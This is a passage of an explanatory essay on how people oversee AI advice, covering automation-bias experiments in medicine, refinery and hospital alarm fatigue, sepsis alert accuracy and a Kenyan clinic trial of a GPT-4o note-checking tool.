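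Committing first makes a person form an opinion, but she can still give it up. A physician who believed the advertised accuracy even had a good reason to. Suppose that she is right 80% of the time, that the AI is right 96% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of two things has happened:

- The AI is right and she is wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192
- She is right and the AI is wrong: 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032

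The AI is therefore right in 0.192 / 0.224, or 86%, of disagreements, and she should usually defer to it.

The number of disagreements should have made her suspicious. With a 96% accurate AI, she would expect to disagree with it on about two in ten recordings. Under the same assumptions, she would have disagreed with the AI in the experiment 2.6 times in the first block, then 4.4, 5 and 8 times in the next three. But nobody had asked her to keep count, and somebody concentrating on one heart sound after another is unlikely to do so.

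The letters office could have a fixed rule that a letter goes to the legal desk whenever the deadline the clerk wrote down differs from the one in the draft, whichever she now believes. The office would then not have to rely on her willingness to stick with her own answer.

The order of work also matters less when the AI is good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnoses with theirs. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, although physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

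The same trial found that the physicians' answers also influenced the AI's. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but physicians who answered first had to type their answers into the conversation. In 48% of the sampled cases where the physician went first, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An office that wants independent answers from a clerk and a model has to withhold each one's answer from the other.

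### Two standards of successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two ways to judge whether human oversight works. Under one standard, the person and the AI together must do better than the AI alone. Under the other, they must do no worse than the person alone. Their own experiment never met both at once:

| Block | AI alone | Better than the AI alone? | At least as good as people alone? |
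|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | No | No shortfall reported |
| 2 | 60% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | Yes | No |

In the first block, when the AI was good, participants overruled it too often and scored 81%, while accepting every verdict would have given them 90%. Later, when the AI was bad, they corrected some of its errors but would have done better without it. A hospital that measured only how much its doctors improved on the AI would have recorded its best result in the last block, where the AI scored zero and the doctors scored 58%.

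The letters office can fail either standard. In the earlier example, the model wrote 30 bad drafts a day and the clerks let six through, so the office did better than the model alone. If the clerks used to write ten bad letters a day themselves, the office also does better than before. But if they used to write four, it does worse, and a report that the clerks catch 80% of the model's errors would not show this.

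Now suppose a new model writes only three bad drafts a day. The clerks catch two of them but spoil four good drafts by "correcting" them, so five bad letters go out. That is fewer than the ten the clerks used to write, but more than the three that would go out if they left the model's drafts alone.

The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial were in a similar position. Those who used the AI clearly outperformed those who didn't, but they did not outperform the AI alone, which averaged 87%.

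The more important standard depends on what the organisation would do otherwise. If it would let the AI work alone, it needs to know whether reviewers improve the results. If it would go back to having people do the work, it needs to compare the reviewed results with what people achieved without the AI. That requires a record from before the AI arrived, which is hard to reconstruct later.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

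Other experiments have used a simpler design, in which the advice is sometimes wrong but doesn't get worse over time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

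*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of flawed language-model advice, conducted with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

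In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast findings with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. The wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points.

| Participants | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
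| Radiologists rating mammograms, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists rating mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists rating mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Residents choosing the next step in breast cases, early stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents choosing the next step in breast cases, advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Physicians diagnosing written cases (three of six recommendations wrong) | 84.9% | 73.3% |

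The drop in the last row, 14 points after statistical adjustment, looks small partly because it averages over all six cases. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the drop on the three flawed cases would be about 28 points. Physicians could have ignored the advice, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial shows that trained physicians remained vulnerable to flawed advice. As Sánchez notes, it doesn't show that the course was useless, because it had no group of untrained physicians.

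Experience seems to offer some protection, but the studies disagree about how much. Advanced residents almost ignored the wrong risk estimates, while even very experienced radiologists lost more than a third of their accuracy on mammograms, possibly because the residents read a description of the findings next to an estimate that plainly contradicted it, whereas the radiologists had to interpret an image. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, but it included only 11 experienced doctors, which is too few to settle the matter.

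The drops in the table also overstate the harm because they compare wrong advice with correct advice, so some of the lost accuracy is help that people would not have had without the AI. A small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews makes a better comparison, because ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find.

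These tests all contained far more errors than a good product would make, and no patient's health depended on the answers. They are good evidence that wrong advice misleads qualified people, but not a reliable measure of how often this happens in ordinary practice.

### Is it the AI label?

People may defer to almost any advice, whatever its source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to a colleague or an AI. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the proposed mark was too low. Others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2, so the proposed mark was too high. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

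When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave a final mark that was 1.4 points from the fair one on average. Labelling the proposed mark as an AI's increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%, so teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had proposed them. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. There is therefore no sign that teachers overcorrected the AI in either case.

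The label had a much smaller effect than the proposed mark itself. An unchanged 5 would have been three points off, and even when it carried a colleague's name, teachers corrected only about half of that error, which they could have worked out from the list. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians who received the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Reminding a reviewer that a draft comes from a machine will probably not help much if she struggles to set aside any answer already in front of her.

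Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh marks because they saw the AI as competent. That explanation doesn't fit well with their finding that teachers rated the human colleague as more able in both situations. They also asked for these opinions only after the teachers had given their marks.

### Using good advice too little

Radiologists sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject information because an algorithm supplied it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

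The best evidence of neglect comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, measured by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. They moved their estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough.

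The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight is still better off than she would be without it, but ignoring the overlap can leave her worse off. In the experiment, the predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

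Overuse and underuse can come from the same habit. A person who always moves partway towards the machine's answer will move too little when the machine is right and too much when it is wrong. The participants listening to heart sounds did both within one session. They needed to know which block they were in, because advice to trust the AI less would have lowered their scores in the first block, and advice to trust it more would have lowered them in the last.

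### Skill after routine use

Reviewers can also lose the skills they need to review well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, studied colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen help doctors find adenomas. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with such a system and in 40.4% without it.

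Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI routinely. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study can't establish that the AI caused the drop. Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones. Seasonal or other changes at the centres could also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether a loss would last. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill that met the review's criteria.

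If the loss of skill is real, it is an example of Bainbridge's irony of automation. It would also make it easier for the AI-assisted workflow to outperform people working alone. A hospital that measured its unaided doctors only after a year of routine AI use would be comparing the new workflow with doctors whose skills had declined. An office should therefore measure its clerks' work before it introduces the model, and keep giving them some letters to write without it.

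### Who should notice that the model has changed

The US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). This assumes that people review effectively and consistently, but AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that they do not always do so. Even a good reviewer who sees one case at a time has little chance of noticing a gradual change in the error rate.

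Suppose again that a physician is right on 80% of recordings and reads ten a week. If the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, her expected number of disagreements with it rises from 2.6 a week to 4.4. But even at 90% accuracy, she would see four or more disagreements in about a quarter of weeks, so one such week is only weak evidence that the AI has got worse. A hospital with 48 such physicians would see the weekly total rise from about 125 to about 211 out of 480, a jump that would hardly ever happen by chance.

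The history of the Epic Sepsis Model suggests that this difference matters in practice. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Sánchez points out that clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time and could not judge its performance across a whole population.

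The organisation should therefore be responsible for detecting drift. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect it with monitoring tools. The physician remains responsible for her patient, about whom she may have information that the AI lacks. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, giving radiologists the patient's clinical history improved their diagnoses.

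Cognitive forcing might be more useful to the organisation than to the person who has to do it. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with or override an AI, though nobody has yet validated this as a safety measure. The hospital would have to record clinicians' first answers, because people defer to the AI. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, participants who were right 80% of the time without the AI would at first have disagreed with it on eight recordings in ten, but their final answers differed from the AI's on only about five.

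A rise in disagreements doesn't show whether the physicians or the AI are wrong. The hospital may have hired inexperienced staff or begun to see different patients, so someone has to examine a sample of the cases. The hospital can also run the AI every morning on the same 100 recordings with known diagnoses. If the AI makes 40 mistakes where it used to make 10, the software has a fault. This test wouldn't reveal mistakes on a new group of patients, so the hospital needs the disagreement counts too.

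A workflow can help individual reviewers directly. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a rating of each recommendation based on three other language models.

The organisation also has to tell its staff quickly when it finds a fault in the model. The participants listening to heart sounds lost confidence in their unaided judgements even though these were as accurate as before, and a physician who keeps blaming herself when she and the model disagree will keep deferring to a faulty model.

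## Refinery and hospital alarms: how warnings come to be ignored

An organisation that finds a fault in its AI model has to warn the people who use it, and may also want software that warns them about individual outputs. Refineries and hospitals have relied on automatic warnings for decades, but their staff often ignore them, sometimes because they have learned that the warnings are usually wrong and sometimes because they get more than they can handle. These two problems need different remedies.

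### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reported on it in 1997. Lightning had started a fire that morning, and the operators shut down most of the plant but kept one large unit running. A valve in that unit stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind the valve and spilled into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. It overfilled a drum there, flowed into a corroded pipe and broke it, releasing about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which ignited.

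According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, the staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The warnings about the real problem were lost among the rest.

The alarm priorities did not help the operators find the important alarms, because 87% of the plant's 2,040 alarms appeared as high priority, even though many only conveyed information. The screens also gave no overview of the process, so the operators could not easily see that more liquid was entering the unit than leaving it. They had 2.4 seconds for each alarm, however diligent they were.

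### Rules for alarms

The accident led HSE to take a more critical approach to alarms and to publish guidance on them, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Two industry documents now set the usual rules. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, first appeared in 1999, and its fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA, an automation society, published the American standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and updated it in 2016.

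The first rule is that every alarm needs a defined response. HSE adds that the operator must have enough time to respond before the situation gets worse. An event that requires no action may belong in a log, but it should not set off an alarm. "This draft may contain an error" would be a poor alarm for the letters office. A better one would be "The draft gives 14 May as the deadline, but the case file gives 4 May. Correct the draft or send it to the legal desk," because the clerk can check it in seconds and knows what to do next.

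The rules also limit how many alarms one operator receives. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from a chemical engineers' body, lists these targets from the two documents:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate in steady running | About 1 alarm per 10 minutes |
| Highest number in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% |
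| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% |

The average allows an operator about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. At Milford Haven, the alarms came to about 125 per operator in ten minutes. The centre notes that its targets suit large plants with central control rooms and that other workplaces have to adjust them.

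The last target limits how many alarms can be high priority, because operators learn little from that label if most alarms have it. The three-colour warnings that clinicians see in Nairobi also rank problems by urgency.

To meet the targets, a plant reviews its alarms in a process called rationalisation. A team of specialists and operators asks why each alarm exists, what the operator should do about it and how urgent it is, and records the reasons. This takes a lot of work, so a plant with a tolerable system may start with the few alarms that go off most often. The team can estimate the benefit of proposed changes by applying them to the past month's alarms and counting how many would have remained. An office could test a new warning on last month's drafts in the same way.

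HSE's *Control systems* typically credits an operator's response to an alarm with only a tenfold reduction in risk, even when the alarms are good. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and monitoring to keep them up to standard, the reduction may reach a hundredfold at best.

### Alarms on hospital wards

Hospital monitors raise an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, breathing or another measurement looks abnormal. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

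Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of only six kinds and judged 88.8% of them false. True alarms might not require action either. Of 168 alarms that correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% concerned episodes too short to need treatment.

Many of the alarms had simple causes. A patient brushing their teeth can disturb the signal enough to set off an alarm for a stopped heart. The hospital had also set the monitors to beep for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, although the manufacturer's default was a silent message. Some patients have this rhythm all the time, so Drew and colleagues recommend an alarm only when it starts or stops.

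For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at an American children's hospital for 210 hours to find out whether nonactionable alarms slow nurses down. They classed an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the general ward.

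They then looked at potentially critical alarms that went off while no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window, and counted the patient's nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. A statistical model gave these response times:

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
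| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, the median response was slightly faster in the top group (8.3 minutes) than in the bottom group (9.8 minutes). The slowdown came from the slowest responses. A quarter of the alarms in the top group went unanswered for almost an hour or longer, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the bottom group.

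The results fit alarm fatigue but do not establish it. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be busier, or she may know that the child's sensor keeps slipping.

Bonafide and other colleagues published a larger study in 2017. Becker's Hospital Review reported that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in 551 hours of video were actionable, or about one in 235. This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not predict how fast nurses responded. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure might matter more. If so, a few hours with fewer false alarms would do little to speed up the responses of a nurse who has heard them for years.

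### Disbelief and overload

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) attributes alarm fatigue to the large number of alarms and their low precision, but says good evidence on the size of the effect is lacking. The two causes usually occur together on a ward, which makes them hard to separate.

The clearest evidence for disbelief comes from laboratories, where researchers can change the share of true alarms and keep everything else the same. Bonafide and colleagues cite two 1995 experiments, by Getty and colleagues and by Bliss and colleagues, as showing that people quickly learn to ignore alarms or respond more slowly when many are false. Bliss and colleagues found probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the share of alarms they expect to be true. If one alarm in five is true, they respond to about one in five. Because they can't tell which alarms are true,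 they miss about four-fifths of the real problems.

According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, the nurses in the 2017 study took 1.2 minutes to respond to an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to respond to other alarms. They evidently still trusted some alarms, or at least thought them too serious to ignore.

Milford Haven is the clearest case of overload, because two people could not have dealt with 275 alarms in 11 minutes even if every one had been true. The 2017 study also has some evidence of overload. Nurses took 3.5 minutes to respond when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had more than one, and response times rose by 15% with every hour of a shift. These are only associations, and a nurse with a single patient also knows that patient better.

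The IChemE Safety Centre treats too many alarms during normal running as a sign that operators will stop believing them, and too many during an upset as a sign that operators will give up on the alarms and look for the cause some other way. A plant with an acceptable average alarm rate can still overwhelm its operators during an upset, when they most need the alarms.

If staff ignore alarms because they don't believe them, the hospital needs to ensure that a larger share of its alarms are real. It can set limits to suit each patient, wait a few seconds before sounding an alarm, or check one signal against another. Extra staff would have more time to respond but no more reason to believe the alarms. If staff have more alarms than they can handle, the hospital can add staff, combine repeated alarms, or hold back minor ones during an emergency. Combining repeated alarms does little to restore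 belief if the one that remains is usually false. Removing alarms that never need action helps with both problems, so it is a good place to start. The same applies to coding agents' approval prompts if nearly every action that triggers one is harmless.

### Why a better assistant makes warnings less precise

Suppose the letters office buys a detector that marks doubtful drafts. It flags 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of correct ones. With 30 wrong drafts in the day's 1,000, the clerks get 0.80 × 30 = 24 true warnings and 0.10 × 970 = 97 false ones. In general:

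precision = (e × d) / (e × d + (1 − e) × f)

Here e is the model's error rate, d the share of wrong drafts that the detector flags, and f the share of correct drafts that it flags. Now suppose a new version of the model makes a tenth as many errors and the detector stays the same:

| Each day | Error rate 3% | Error rate 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 30 | 3 |
| True warnings | 24 | 2.4 |
| False warnings | 97 | 99.7 |
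| Precision | 20% | 2% |
| Wrong drafts without a warning | 6 | 0.6 |

The clerks get almost as many warnings as before, but only about two in 100 are true. Each of the four clerks sees about 128 warnings in a five-day week, and only three are true, so a clerk would be right to think that nearly every warning is false.

Even a detector that flagged every wrong draft would raise precision only to about 3%. To bring precision back to 20%, the office would have to cut the share of correct drafts flagged from 10% to about 1%.

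With the original model, each clerk gets about 30 warnings in an eight-hour day, or one every 16 minutes. That is within the refinery target of at most one every ten minutes, so volume is not the problem here. An office that tracked only the number of warnings would see nothing wrong with either version.

Suppose the clerks check only flagged drafts, and respond to warnings in proportion to their precision, as in the laboratory. With the original model, they would check one warning in five and catch about five errors a day. That would let 25 bad replies go out, compared with six if they checked every warning and caught every flagged error. With the new model, they would catch one error every 18 working days or so, and about three bad replies would go out each day. The office would still be better off with the new model, even if everyone ignored the detector. But it would be paying for a safeguard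 that does almost nothing, and if the error rate rose again, the clerks might take some time to start heeding the warnings.

The detector can still save work if the clerks use its flags as a list of drafts to read. Checking the new model's 102 flagged drafts at two minutes each takes 3.4 hours and finds 2.4 errors, or about 85 minutes per error. Reading all 1,000 drafts takes 33 hours and finds three errors at most, or about 11 hours per error. Whether 85 minutes is worth it depends on how much harm a wrong letter does. A manager who wants the clerks to do this should tell them in advance that about 98 in 100 flagged drafts will be fine.

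If each warning shows the evidence for it, such as the two conflicting dates, the clerk might need only ten seconds to dismiss a false one. Dismissing all 102 would then take 17 minutes.

### Sepsis alerts: accuracy

The arithmetic is nearly the same for hospital software that predicts sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), 3.3% of 31,951 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 62% of these stays and 12.4% of the others. The formula gives a precision of about 15%, which matches the study's count of six false alerts for every true one.

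Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, whose first version had missed two-thirds of cases in an independent evaluation. As of August 2025, 731 American hospitals used the new version. The researchers followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they chose the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

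| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Other visits flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

Sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth than in Oregon, so a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, even though its false-alarm rate was a third of Oregon's. The alert threshold also varied, from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more alerts than it expected or miss more cases.

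These figures count each visit once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. If staff responded to every high score, they would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 of them to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend silencing repeat alerts, and simulated a rule that blocks them for eight hours after the first. That would reduce the number of alerts, but the first alert would still be wrong for at least 74% of the patients flagged.

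The new version outperformed the old one at all four sites. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The study measured the accuracy of the alerts, so it can't show whether patients benefited from the extra time.

### Sepsis alerts: effect on care

A randomised trial by Arabi and colleagues (2025) measured how a simpler alert, based on a fixed rule instead of a learned model, affected patients at five Saudi hospitals. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. Staff then had a set procedure for assessing the patient and calling for help. Wards switched to the alerts one group at a time, in random order, and until then the same rule ran without alerting staff.

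The alerts flagged 14.6% of the 29,442 patients on wards that used them, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*. Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises medical trials, gives these figures for the flagged patients:

| | Visible alerts | Silent alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse acknowledged the alert | 73.4% | 12.2% |
| Lactate blood test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
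| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |

Some patients in the silent group had alerts that staff could see, partly because they moved between wards.

About 3.2% of all patients died in hospital within 90 days on wards with visible alerts, and 3.1% on the others. After adjustment for differences between wards and over time, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Some adjustment was necessary because the wards switched during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, so it depends on the adjustment being right. Patients in the alert group were also more likely to start kidney dialysis and to catch *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. These differences remained after adjustment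 and may mean that some patients received unnecessary treatment.

The trial is still encouraging because it suggests that a crude alert can help when it comes with a procedure. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) describes similar evidence from a study of another sepsis system, TREWS, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. The study did not randomize response times, so those patients may have differed in other ways. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026), a systematic review, finds that studies often do not settle who should receive an alert and at what threshold staff should escalate.

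Acknowledging an alert is also different from acting on it. In the Saudi trial, nurses acknowledged nearly three-quarters of the visible alerts, but at least 71% of the flagged patients received neither the blood test nor fluids within 12 hours, though many of them probably needed neither. The letters office would likewise learn little about whether its clerks check the draft by counting how often they click "seen". It would learn more by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the clerks catch.

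## Kenyan clinics: a model that warns clinicians about their own errors

Penda Health, a chain of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, reverses the order used in the letters office, where the model drafts and a clerk checks. A clinician examines the patient and enters a diagnosis and treatment, and a language model checks her notes as she goes. She forms her own view first, as in cognitive forcing, so a machine's draft can't sway her. But she may ignore the model's warnings, as nurses do with alarms, or follow one that is wrong.

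### How AI Consult works

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship, and often has no specialist to ask. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool Penda built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get the model's comments. They did so in about 60% of visits, and often didn't use correct advice. Clinicians who have overlooked something also have no particular reason to click the button.

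The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever the clinician fills in an important field (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the model the notes so far, without the patient's name. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
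|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which she can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which she must acknowledge before continuing |

Clinicians get seven or eight of these outputs per visit, but only the red ones interrupt them. Yellow ones can still matter. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. The software would have let her ignore the alert, but she checked and heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

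### Timing and thresholds

Penda first had the model check the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient, and they were uncomfortable taking it back. Penda therefore moved the checks to when the clinician leaves a field in the notes. This helps only if the clinician types during the visit. Some wrote their notes later, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so Penda had to coach them to type during the visit.

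Acknowledging a red alert could also set off another one. A clinician might be typing in one field when an alert appeared about the previous field. When she clicked to acknowledge it, the software acted as if she had left the current field and checked her half-finished notes. Penda's engineers fixed this by stopping acknowledgements from triggering checks.

Incomplete patient histories also set off too many red alerts. The missing details were reasonable to ask for, but recording all of them would have required too large a change in how clinicians worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because later decisions depend on them. This follows the refinery rule that an alarm needs a response somebody will actually make. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the model also flagged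 missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

Penda added the green tick because clinicians who saw no alert kept waiting in case one was still coming. The tick saves time but may reassure clinicians too much, since many visits that ended with a green output still contained errors.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran silently, so that Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although the two groups they describe add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The clinicians with the tool made fewer errors:

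| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. The later reductions imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where clinicians had the tool.

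Penda's managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red output still unresolved. At first this was 35–40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those who didn't. Around the end of the first month, Penda made the tool faster and more reliable and began coaching the clinicians who used it. It showed each clinician her own figure and her rank among colleagues, and experienced users coached the others every week. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest.

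Penda coached only the clinicians who had the tool, so the study can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of weekly attention to their mistakes. The study also didn't assign patients to clinicians at random. Clinics in one part of the city accounted for 43% of the visits with the tool and 34% of those without it. Adjusting for clinic and some patient characteristics hardly changed the results for diagnosis and treatment.

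OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physicians who rated the notes and helped to analyse and report the results. Seven of the 18 authors work there, and most of the others work for Penda. The physicians did not know which group's notes they were rating, which limits how much these interests could have affected the ratings.

Those ratings were imprecise, though. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A more serious concern is that clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end. A physician who sees only the notes can't always tell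 whether the examination was better or just described better.

The same doubt applies to what clinicians learned from the tool. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the model's first output in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. If a clinician now measures a child's oxygen level because she expects a warning otherwise, the child benefits, but she may also have learned which phrases keep the pop-ups away. When Korom and colleagues had language models rate the notes, GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. They suggest that such gaps may reflect Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, because a language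 model had also been checking the notes as clinicians wrote them.

Treatment errors were less common after a green output, but they were still frequent. The physicians found them in 68% of visits where the last output on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For tests, error rates did not differ significantly by colour.

### The randomised trial

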